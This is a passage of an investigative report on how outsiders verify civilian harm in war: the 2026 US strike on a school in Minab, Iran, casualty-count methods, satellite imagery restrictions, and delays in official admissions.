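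The video's obvious weakness is that one side in the war released it, so Mehr could choose which seconds to show. But it could not easily have invented a scene that fitted the satellite images and the damage. Several independent weapons specialists agreed with Ball. Jeffrey Lewis, another specialist, was more cautious. He said in OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) that the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk, but the picture was too poor to identify it precisely.

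More importantly, the video shows the missile hitting a neighbouring building, probably a clinic, rather than the school. Smoke is already rising from where the school stood. A Sky News report, carried in Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026), said the video suggested that a Tomahawk had hit the school. That inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the video shows. The video did establish, with high confidence, that US forces attacked the adjoining compound shortly after the school was hit.

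This made Trump's version unlikely. For it to be true, an Iranian missile would have had to hit the school just before American missiles hit the buildings around it. Trump then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too. PBS's fact-checkers found no evidence for this, and pointed to Central Command's footage of the US Navy launching Tomahawks that day.

### Fragments and a second wave

Iranian state media also published the photographs of missile parts that the New York Times matched to Tomahawks. One part, a satellite antenna, carried the name of Ball Aerospace, a manufacturer in Colorado. Researchers linked other markings to a September 2014 contract for Raytheon to build 231 Tomahawks for the US Navy. The Times could not confirm where the parts were found. Several missiles had hit Minab, so even genuine fragments could have come from one that struck the base.

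Later in March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* geolocated both. One shows the area around the school under attack, and the other shows Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings inside the Guard compound. Bellingcat concluded on 27 March, from the visible damage and the position of the sun, that there had probably been a gap between the strikes. This strengthened the case that the school and the base had been targets in one American operation, but the footage again came from Iran's government.

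The research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News published the most detailed reconstruction on 16 July, after four and a half months of work with videos, satellite images, 3D models and survivors' accounts. They put the first strikes at about 11:22 a.m. The provincial governor had said 10:45, and several early reports had relied on similar times. According to the reconstruction, nine strikes hit the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. For a stray Iranian missile to have hit the school, it would have had to land in the middle of that sequence.

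Forensic Architecture also argued that US forces could have noticed their mistake before they attacked the area again, at about 2:30 p.m. The argument is only partly convincing. The first news reports came 43 minutes before the second wave. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 km per hour, so one that hit at 2:30 could have been launched from 630 km away when the first report appeared. Operators can redirect a Tomahawk in flight, but somebody would have had to read the news, believe it and pass it on very quickly. The military had longer to examine its own images, because three hours had passed since the first wave, but outsiders don't know whether it had any.

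### What officials leaked

The first leak came on 5 March, before Trump's denial, when Reuters reported that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The New York Times, as summarised by Middle East Eye, attributed the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which officers at Central Command had used to draw up the target coordinates.

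The leaked accounts were consistent about who had fired but less so about why. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person said that the school building had been labelled a factory and approved as a target. A second knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether the military had mistaken the school for the depot or had aimed at the depot and missed. Of these three possible errors, only the last would mean that the missile did not go where planners had sent it.

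According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN reported further leaks in July from three sources, who said the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If so, people went ahead after the system had flagged the problem, so the failure was more than a forgotten database entry.

Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September, in an article by Ben Bartenstein and Krishna Karra. Officials told them that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and described the strike as a "cascade of preventable failures". The officials blamed gaps in the information about the site, pressure to compile targets quickly, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*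 (2026), an NPR report from March, had already made the staff cuts public, saying that Hegseth had drastically scaled back an office Congress had created to prevent such accidents.

Reports differ about how soon the military knew. An official told AP that the military knew at once that it had conducted strikes nearby, but took time to verify that a school had been hit. Bloomberg's sources said that staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, and CNN's said that officials understood within days how the mistake had happened. These accounts could all be true, since explaining a strike takes longer than finding it in a log. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people in the Pentagon had known for about a week when the president blamed Iran, though nobody has shown that they had told him.

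These sources are all anonymous, and none of the leaked documents is public. Their account of American responsibility is still hard to dismiss, because several news organisations reported it separately and it fits what outsiders had found from images. There is little outside evidence to test what they say about the causes.

### What survivors and parents added

Amnesty International had very little testimony at first. For its March investigation, it interviewed only three people, all outside Iran: a teacher, a resident of Minab and a human rights defender from the Baluchi minority. It also analysed more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, and consulted an independent forensic pathologist.

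Survivors and relatives spoke to reporters over the following months. They explained that parents were among the dead because staff had phoned them to collect their children, which satellite images could not have shown. Arab News' *Iranian parents still gripped by grief, six months after school strike* (2026) includes an interview with Masoumeh Zakeri, whose nine-year-old daughter Motahreh had talked about the coming holidays the night before the strike. Another mother said on Democracy Now! that, a month after the strike, officials gave her the remains of her ten-year-old son, Mohammad Taha, wrapped in a shroud the size of a newborn.

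One part of the testimony is hard to reconcile with the physical evidence. Two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved father told journalists that pupils survived a first hit on the school, that the principal moved them to a prayer room and telephoned parents, and that a second missile then killed most of those sheltering there. Later investigations found that two missiles had struck the school. But a first wave lasting 90 seconds leaves almost no time for those calls, and by 2:30 p.m. rescuers had been digging in the ruins for two hours. The calls may have been the ones staff made before any missile landed, which people later remembered in a different order. The reconstruction may also have the timing of one missile wrong. Investigators have not clearly settled whether the witnesses' account is right, which matters because a second hit on sheltering children would make the attack look worse.

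People in Minab may not have felt free to speak openly. Many families at the school had ties to the Guard, and Iran's government has made the dead children into national symbols. Parents had little reason to invent their children's deaths, but they might well have kept quiet about any military activity nearby.

### How many people died

The number that spread around the world in March was about 175. The best-supported figures are lower.

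| Date | Deaths given | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 5 | First Iranian news reports |
| 1 March | About 150 | State media, soon afterwards 168 |
| Early March | 165 to 180 | Range in state media reports |
| 3 March | 150 | Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency |
| 9 April | 156 | Minab's prosecutor, as a final toll |
| By July | 157 | Airwars, from names it had identified |
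| 22 November | 168 | Iran's Press TV |

Reuters attributed the figure of 175 to Iranian officials and described it as the number killed that day in Minab, so it may have included people who died elsewhere in the town. Early counts were also difficult because many bodies were in pieces. In July, officials said further searches had found 62 body fragments from 32 pupils. Hospitals and morgues could easily have counted some victims twice before DNA tests identified them.

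The prosecutor's total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child. Mizan's earlier list also had 120 children, but it counted 66 boys and 54 girls, while the later one has 73 boys and 47 girls. Most of the world's press called the school a girls' school, but both lists show that more boys than girls died there.

Airwars spent months collecting names and ages from open sources. Its list of 157 victims includes 123 children, according to a summary of the AP investigation attributed to The Independent. The three extra children may be the three pupils whose remains searchers never found, although the published totals don't show this. Airwars' list is the stronger evidence because others can check it name by name, and its total is within one of the prosecutor's. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School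 Strike* (2026) gives Press TV's figure of 168 and the same count of 123 children, so the remaining disagreement seems to be about adults.

### The United Nations finding

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran began investigating the strike in March and reported in mid-September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that the attack was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. It said that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

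"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding about the point of impact is better supported than the finding of recklessness, because it fits the pattern of damage and the leaks about a target list. Recklessness depends on what people knew, which outsiders can only infer. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, had said in March that an honest mistake would not necessarily be a war crime, but a reckless lack of care over old data might be. CNN's report of ignored warnings would support recklessness if the inquiry's file confirms it.

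In the same report, the mission also found grounds to believe that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity, so it is hard to accuse the mission of repeating Tehran's case. Human Rights Watch had also criticised both sides. It said that if the compound was in military use, Iran had put the pupils at unnecessary risk by having a school next to it.

Lawyers have continued to work without the Pentagon's evidence. In March, Orenstein (2026) analysed the strike in *When Intelligence Fails* as a targeting failure from which the military should learn. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still using the available evidence to assess the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. That month, Press TV reported that Iran had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

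### The report the Pentagon has not published

On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International. Three days later Hegseth promised a thorough investigation, and the Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command.

On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said that the inquiry was nearly finished. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that he called it "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Satellite images show that the school had been behind its own wall for almost ten years, which contradicts his claim that it was on the base. The images do not show what was inside the base's buildings. Minab's mayor said that the military had left about 15 years earlier, while Forensic Architecture thought the base was probably still in use for administration.

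A draft may already have existed by then. Members of Congress said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held on to it, Egypt Independent reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence. On 13 July, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand and including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, demanded that the Pentagon release its findings, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

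In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), both strongly critical of the administration, picked up the story. Crust News adds that the report had been nearly complete for months. On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and its results would come out in due course, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

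No report came out before the elections. On 9 November a Republican congressman, Thomas Massie, cited the school in an article of impeachment against Hegseth. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published them by 5 December. Officially, the United States has neither accepted responsibility nor repeated the claim that Iran did it. Trump now says that "mistakes are made" and that nobody did it on purpose.

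### Why the school was a target

Outsiders have not been able to establish why the building was on a target list. The leaks suggest that the cause was old DIA data from when the building belonged to the base, and the satellite history makes this plausible. But Radio Zamaneh points out that it is still unclear how the data stayed on the list for so long, and whether time pressure or a failed final review contributed. The crater would look the same whether an update never reached the database, reached one database but not the one planners used, or someone saw a warning and decided there was no time to act on it.

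The role of AI is just as uncertain. Maven, a system built by Palantir, combines satellite, drone and intelligence data to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, it very probably supported this one too, but "supported" could mean that Maven proposed the school as a target, or only that it displayed a target people had chosen years before. Planners working on paper could have made the same mistake with the same old data. Maven's speed may have mattered more than any error it made, if it left reviewers less time to check each building.

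Bloomberg's sources blamed overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly included Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part Claude had played. Outsiders could identify the missile's make from a few seconds of video, but only the military's records of how the target was proposed, checked and approved could show what the software contributed. Central Command's answer about the al-Rawi strike suggests those records may be incomplete.

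## Which harms do outside methods miss?

Many deaths of people killed alone, such as a man on a country road, never reach any list because they leave much less evidence than a strike like the one on Minab. That strike was about as visible as a strike can be, because it hit a school in a town in daylight and killed more than 150 people, a week before satellite companies began withholding pictures of the region.

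### Large strikes and single deaths

Statisticians call this problem selection bias. The deaths that reach a list differ systematically from those that don't, so the list distorts the picture of the war even if every entry is true. Megan Price and Patrick Ball work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American organisation that does statistics for truth commissions and courts. In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (2014), they examined the records of Iraq Body Count, which collects press reports of civilian deaths. Events with many victims usually had several sources, while events with one or two victims often had only one. If many small events have a single source, many other small events probably have none.

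Suppose each death has a one-in-ten chance of prompting a report, independently of the others, and one report is enough to put every death in a strike on record. A strike that kills one person then has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded, and a strike that kills 20 has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If a force killed 100 people in five strikes of 20, about 88 of the deaths would be on record on average, compared with about ten if it killed them one at a time.

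Real figures from Iraq show a similar gap. In 2013, Dustin Carpenter, Tova Fuller and Les Roberts compared leaked US military logs with Iraq Body Count. They found likely matches for about 94 per cent of the logged events that killed 20 or more people, but for only about 17 per cent of single killings. Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of telling one shooting in Baghdad from another on the same day, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

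Deaths in small, remote incidents are less likely to be recorded, because a hamlet may have none of the hospitals, mobile coverage, reporters and residents' Facebook groups that a city has. Those that are recorded tend to get a weaker grade, because Airwars requires two sources to rate an incident "fair".

This bias matters most when people compare places or periods. If an air force stops bombing buildings and starts hitting single vehicles, the recorded toll will fall faster than the real one. A drop in recorded deaths can also mean that the people who kept the records have fled. Khan and Gopal's survey of bombed sites in Iraq avoided much of this bias, but such a survey requires investigators who can visit the sites in person.

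### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Two incomplete lists of the dead can give an estimate of how many people are on neither. If the first list has n1 names, the second has n2, and m names are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

If one list records 120 deaths, another records 80, and 40 names appear on both, then half of the second list is also on the first. This suggests that the first list contains half of all deaths, so the total would be 120 × 80 / 40 = 240. Together the lists name 120 + 80 − 40 = 160 people, which would leave 80 deaths on neither list.

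Airwars's check of its Gaza names against the health ministry's list allows a rough calculation of this kind. If the people Airwars named were typical of the dead, the 75 per cent match means the ministry had listed three-quarters of all deaths. The total for those weeks would then be about 9,300 (the roughly 7,000 deaths the ministry listed, divided by 0.75). This estimate would be too high if spelling differences prevented some names from matching. It would be too low if people whose relatives mourned them online were also more likely to have passed through a hospital.

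That second error is more serious, because the formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If 400 people had died, independent lists of 120 and 80 would share about 120 × 80 / 400 = 24 names. But if one famous strike put another 16 of the same people on both lists, they would share 40, and the formula would again give 240, which is 160 too few. Lists drawn from the same well-covered places nearly always overlap too much. Lists can also overlap too little, for example when two rival parties each record only their own dead, and the estimate is then too high.

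An estimate based on the overlap between two lists misses deaths that had no chance of appearing on either. If another 300 people had died in villages that neither group of researchers could contact, both lists and the estimate would be the same.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues did this for Gaza in a 2025 *Lancet* paper, using hospital records, an online survey by the health ministry and obituaries on social media. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury by the end of June 2024 (range about 55,000 to 79,000), while the ministry had counted 37,877. This is good evidence that the official toll was too low, though the exact size of the gap depends on the model.

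Peru shows how much the model can matter. In 2003 the country's truth commission, working with Ball, estimated that about 69,000 people had died in its internal conflict, nearly three times as many as were on the lists. Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data in 2019 and estimated about 48,000 deaths. He also concluded that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path guerrillas, the reverse of the commission's finding. Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier disputed his methods. Both sides agreed that the lists missed many deaths, but their disagreement over who did most of the killing depended on assumptions about those unlisted deaths.

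### Somalia, El Fasher and boats at sea

The US military has bombed al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, in rural southern Somalia for years. Al-Shabaab ordered phone companies to cut off mobile internet in its territory in 2014, and foreign investigators cannot safely go there. By early 2019 US Africa Command had carried out more than 100 strikes in about two years and said that none had killed a civilian. Amnesty International then published *The Hidden US War in Somalia*, which examined five incidents and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians. Its researchers worked remotely from satellite images, photographs of fragments and more than 150 interviews.

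Amnesty had looked closely at five strikes in Somalia, fewer than one in twenty. A few weeks later, after a review that Amnesty's work had helped prompt, Africa Command admitted that an April 2018 strike, which was not among those five, had killed a woman and a child. Somalia is probably the clearest case of harm that outsiders miss because it happens a few people at a time, among families who have no easy way to make it public.

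In El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur in Sudan, the killing was on a huge scale, but communications went down and witnesses were cut off. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, had captured the city on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about 18 months. Within days, Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab reported that satellite images showed clusters of objects 1.3 to 2 metres long, the size of human bodies, some beside reddish stains. The objects were absent from earlier images.

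By December the lab had identified 150 such clusters. Almost 60 had disappeared within about a month, and disturbed earth had appeared near some of the killing sites, which suggests that the RSF was disposing of bodies. The images also independently supported the videos that RSF fighters had posted of themselves shooting people. They alerted outsiders to the killings very quickly but could not establish a death toll, because nobody can reliably count the bodies in a heap from orbit, see those inside a hospital, or tell a civilian from a soldier who had thrown away his rifle.

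Counts of the dead came later, from people who had escaped El Fasher. In February 2026 the UN human rights office said it had documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days, largely from interviews with over 140 victims and witnesses, and that the real toll was probably much higher. The satellite images covered a wide area but gave little detail about the killings. They would have shown much less if the RSF had shot the same people indoors or buried them before the next satellite passed.

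Even images are of little use at sea. Since 2 September 2025, US forces have struck boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. By the end of that year, they had announced about 35 strikes and at least 115 deaths. Most of what the public knew about each strike came from the announcement and a short video clip. Investigators cannot geolocate footage of open water because it has no landmarks to match, such as minarets or road junctions. The boats burn or sink, and few bodies or fragments wash ashore.

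Associated Press journalists identified several of the dead men by talking to relatives and neighbours in villages on Venezuela's Paria Peninsula, and families in Colombia and Trinidad came forward with names. But these families connected a missing man to an air strike largely because the US government had announced one. Without the announcement, they would have known only that he had not come home, which happens to fishermen everywhere. Officials later leaked important details about the first strike, including that a second missile had killed survivors. If there have been unannounced strikes, outsiders have very little chance of detecting them.

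### The satellite holds of 2026

Investigators could still obtain satellite images in El Fasher, but in the Iran war they lost access to many of them. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, more often than any other commercial provider, so its archive is the obvious place to look for images from the day before and the day after a strike. *Blind Spots* (2026), from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how the company closed that archive in stages.

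| Date in 2026 | Change | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new images by four days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9 to 11 March | The delay becomes 14 days | All of Iran and nearby allied bases added |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, back to about 9 March | Most of the Middle East |
| Early July | Planet releases about 250,000 withheld images | Includes Iran |
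| By early October | Zones closed to image buyers shrink | Middle East and a few places elsewhere |
| 11 November | Researchers describe access as only partly restored | Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon |

CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers about the second step to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March. More importantly, the steps differ in who asked for them. In March, a Planet spokesperson told the trade publication Payload that the longer delay was the company's own decision and that no government body had requested it (*Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*). In April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company said it was complying with a US government request to all satellite imagery providers.

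Planet would not say how large the restricted area was. BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* inferred from images that had disappeared from the company's portal that the restrictions seemed to cover Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza as well as Iran. Vantor, the other large American provider, also limited access, but said it was applying its own long-standing policies and had received no explicit request.

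The hold lasted about three months from the announcement, but the gap in the images lasted nearly four because it began in early March. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports that the pictures released in July showed destruction at almost 800 military sites. Some restrictions continued after July. A New York Times investigation summarised by the Israeli site MigNews found similar blank areas over Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California. Some closed zones still existed in October, when the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks.

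Reports of restricted satellite images in late November 2026 appear to be about the hold that began in the spring, and they show no sign of a new order. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), published in Hungarian on 30 November, says that Planet had restricted images of the Middle East, including Gaza and southern Lebanon, at Washington's request. The same details appeared a day earlier in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which traces them to a New York Times opinion piece of 11 November. In that piece, the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs described restrictions that had lasted for much of the year and noted that Planet had already restored some access.

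Planet's pictures of the school in Minab came out within days because the strike took place before any restriction. Under the 14-day rule, the first images from 28 February would have appeared on 14 March, a week after President Trump blamed Iran. Under the indefinite hold, they would have appeared in July. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the first one to three days matter most because competing accounts are still unsettled then.

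Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that old satellite images are still good enough to establish where someone filmed a video, but without recent ones his team has to qualify its findings more heavily. Investigators can still document well-filmed strikes, but they are more likely to miss strikes that nobody filmed, because a daily satellite picture may be the only hint that something happened there.

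### Was there a good reason for the holds?

The security case for restricting satellite images is serious. A recent image of a base shows an enemy where aircraft and vehicles are parked, and an image taken after an attack shows what was hit and what remains. At the start of the war, an Iranian drone killed six American service members at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and CNN published satellite images of the smoking building before the Pentagon had given details. Planet said it wanted to prevent the use of its images to target allied personnel and civilians. Several news organisations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and imagery from China, so satellite images probably helped it aim.

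Critics answer that Iran did not need American companies' images. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US vendor. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places once the American ones disappeared. If he is right, the holds on American images hurt journalists and aid workers more than they hurt Iran.

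Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the reason for delaying the images but not for withholding them indefinitely. He argued that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem. This is convincing for ships, aircraft and troops, which move, but less so for a fuel depot or a radar station, where a month-old image might still show an attacker whether repairs are under way. Lair suspected that the real motive was embarrassment over what the images had revealed, but he called this a guess, and nobody has published an internal document that would confirm or refute it.

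The area the restrictions cover is harder to defend than the delay. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that they extended to places where US forces are not officially stationed. In Gaza and southern Lebanon, a hold on imagery protects few if any American troops, and it hides the effects of Israeli bombing. A short delay around bases in the Gulf seems reasonable, but an open-ended hold over Gaza needs a justification, and the government has not given one. The Pentagon declined to answer questions about its requests.

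### Shutter control

The US government could have ordered the companies to stop. Since 1992, every American operator of a commercial imaging satellite has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence lets the government order the operator to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". Because the order goes to a satellite company rather than a newspaper, it largely escapes challenge on press freedom grounds.

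No US administration has formally used its power to restrict commercial satellite imaging. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite able to photograph the country in high resolution. Rules introduced in 2020 narrowed the power. They recognise that foreign satellites can supply much of the same material, and require any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

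SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) discusses Planet's hold as shutter control, but Planet said it had received a request for voluntary action. A formal order would have been subject to the 2020 limits, and someone could have asked whether four months over most of the Middle East was the minimum. A request leaves much less to challenge. It is also hard to refuse, because the US government is the satellite imagery companies' largest customer and, according to MigNews, provides as much as 59 per cent of some operators' revenue.

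That leverage may grow, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

### Radar and other substitutes

Investigators replaced some of the missing images with pictures bought from Airbus in France, at a few hundred dollars each, and from resellers in Germany, Australia and South Korea. They also used free images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme. Its Sentinel-2 satellites take ordinary pictures in which one pixel covers about 10 by 10 metres, which is enough to show a flattened neighbourhood but too coarse to make out a car.

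Bellingcat mapped damage across Iran and the Gulf with radar data from another Copernicus satellite, Sentinel-1. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. The satellite sends out radio pulses and measures how much of each one returns. A standing wall and the street in front of it form a right angle that reflects the pulse strongly, while rubble scatters it in many directions. The returning signal therefore usually changes when a building collapses.

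The return also varies from one pass to the next for harmless reasons, such as rain. Ballinger published a method in 2024 that deals with this by comparing many images of the same pixel from before and after a date:

t = (difference between the two averages) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much the return normally varies in each period, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. Suppose a pixel averaged −8 decibels in 25 images before a strike and −10 decibels in five images after it, with s₁ and s₂ both equal to 1 decibel. Then t = 2 / √(1/25 + 1/5), or about 4.1, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only one image after the strike and the same variation, t would be about 2. Across a whole city, many undamaged pixels would have values that high. The satellite passes over every week or two, so a reliable result takes several weeks.

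Ballinger tested the method on more than half a million buildings in 12 cities. Given a random damaged building and a random undamaged one, the method gave the damaged one the higher score 88 per cent of the time in Ukraine and 81 per cent in Gaza. That is accurate enough to map which districts a war has wrecked, but not to establish that a particular house was hit. The method would probably have missed the small, round holes in the roofs at Minab. Radar also cannot show what a building was used for or which weapon struck it, and it does not detect deaths in cars or in the open.

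To examine damage to American bases, the Washington Post used satellite pictures that Iranian media had published of successful strikes. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, recounts that reporters tested whether the pictures were genuine by geolocating 128 of them and checking 109 against Sentinel-2 imagery. The Post counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged.

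The check could confirm only what Iran had chosen to publish. The reporters found ten more damaged structures in older Planet images, which suggests that Iran's images were an incomplete record even of its own successes. A state at war has even less reason to publish pictures of homes that its missiles hit by mistake.

Washington may be able to influence access to European images too. Kelevitch says that by mid-July European authorities had shown they would delay releasing pictures of the Gulf of Oman after a formal US request. A group called Common Space hopes to launch a satellite, independent of any government, for journalists and aid workers, but it still needs funding and a host country.

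Emily Tripp of Airwars drew a different lesson from the blackout, telling CJR that expensive satellite images are becoming necessary for a claim to be believed. Survivors in Somalia or relatives on the Paria Peninsula seldom have such images, so routinely demanding them would add to the selection bias against small and remote strikes.

### Shutdowns, closed borders and deleted footage

The loss of satellite images in Iran came on top of an internet shutdown. The government had imposed a near-total communications blackout in the new year, after an uprising. During the war, connectivity fell to about 1 per cent of its normal level. Michigan Public (2026) reports that researchers trying to verify events in Iran that spring had few videos from civilians and no recent pictures from Planet, two sources they would normally have checked against each other.

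Iran's state news agencies could still publish during the shutdown, which is one reason so much of the footage from Minab came from them. Outsiders were therefore more likely to learn of harm that the government wanted the world to see. Even a strike by the government's enemies could easily have stayed hidden if it killed civilians next to a secret military site.

Governments of countries that Iran attacked also hid harm. CJR reports that Gulf authorities, trying to suppress images of drone strikes, detained dozens of people. Any count of the civilians Iran harmed there is therefore likely to be too low.

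Bans on reporters remove the people best able to look for harm that nobody has posted online. Throughout the two years before the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel kept almost all foreign journalists out of Gaza except on visits escorted by its army. Palestinian journalists went on working there, and Israeli forces killed many of them. Gaza is small and densely populated, and many residents have phones, so news of most large strikes still got out. The ban mainly made the record less detailed, because few experienced investigators from outside could examine a site or interview survivors in person, as Amnesty had done in Raqqa.

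Footage can also disappear after it has reached the internet. Social media companies remove violent and extremist material, much of it with software that cannot distinguish a militant's propaganda from a witness's evidence. For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 online items that its reports had cited, most of them from the previous five years, and found that 619, about 11 per cent, were no longer available. The people who posted them may have removed some of them.

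That figure covers only items researchers had already found and cited. The companies' software often deletes a video within minutes, before archivists can copy it, and nobody outside the companies can count those losses. The companies may keep copies for a time, but they generally release them only to police or courts with the right legal order, which an organisation like Airwars cannot obtain.

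## How long do detection and official admission take?

Outsiders can verify a video within days but still wait years for the responsible force to accept what it shows. This section separates three lags, all counted from the day of the harm. The first ends when somebody publicly reports the harm. The second ends with firm attribution, when public evidence leaves little doubt about which force was responsible. The third ends when that force or its government admits that it harmed civilians.

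| Harm | First public report | Firm attribution | Official admission | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight MH17, 17 July 2014 | Same day | November 2014 (4 months) | None | Russian denial |
| Hawija, Iraq, 3 June 2015 | Within about a day | 18 October 2019 (over 4 years) | 4 November 2019 (over 4 years) | Dutch secrecy |
| Mosul, Iraq, 22 March 2016 | Unclear | 30 March 2023 (7 years) | 25 March 2026 (10 years) | Late attribution, then a three-year inquiry |
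| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | Within about a day | Same day, by the US itself | 17 September 2021 (19 days) | The military's belief that the car held a bomb |
| Saada, Yemen, 28 April 2025 | Within about a day | By October 2025 | 11 August 2026 (15 months) | Slow assessment and late publication |
| Kuhestak, Iran, 1 September 2026 | Within hours | Probable only | None by 5 December 2026 | No published result from the US review |

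Detection took about a day or less wherever the date is known, so it explains very little of the delay in these cases. The slowest admission concerns a Dutch air strike in Mosul. In March 2023, press reports linked the Netherlands to the strike, according to *Ten years after Hawija*, a timeline by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Three years later, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the minister told parliament that there had been no legitimate military target and that the strike had very probably killed seven civilians.

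### How long Airwars takes

Outside organisations have delays too. Airwars published its record of the Kuhestak wedding strike two days after it happened. It took ten days to publish its record of a July strike that injured two people near Khorramabad, and 18 days for one that killed a taxi driver, his wife and their two-year-old son on Qeshm.

Airwars took far longer to publish its records of Israel's attacks on Tehran in June 2025. On 15 June a strike on a residential building killed Sarvenaz Vaezzadeh, who was 31, and the news outlet Iran International shared clips of the burning building that day. Airwars gives the publication date of its record as 7 May 2026, which was 326 days later. A lawyer or member of parliament who needed a sourced record had to wait until then, although anyone following the news could have known about the strike within hours.

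Many other records, including empty entries for Syria, have the same publication date, so Airwars may have uploaded a large batch that day. The dates are also not fully reliable, since one record, about an ambulance crew hurt near Tel Aviv, has a publication date one day before the incident.

The archive also shows that the famous cases in the table above are a biased sample, in which outsiders were comparatively lucky. As of late July 2026, the accused forces had not yet assessed 8,129 of its 14,130 incidents, or about 58 per cent. Suppose a force harms civilians in ten strikes, admits one after a year and another after three years, and never admits the rest. The average lag to admission is two years, but that average leaves out eight of the ten strikes. Recent cases bias the average towards short lags, because any strike from June 2026 that a force had admitted by December must have had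 a lag of six months or less. Harm that nobody ever detected is also missing from the sample, because it has no measurable lag.

### Kabul: 19 days

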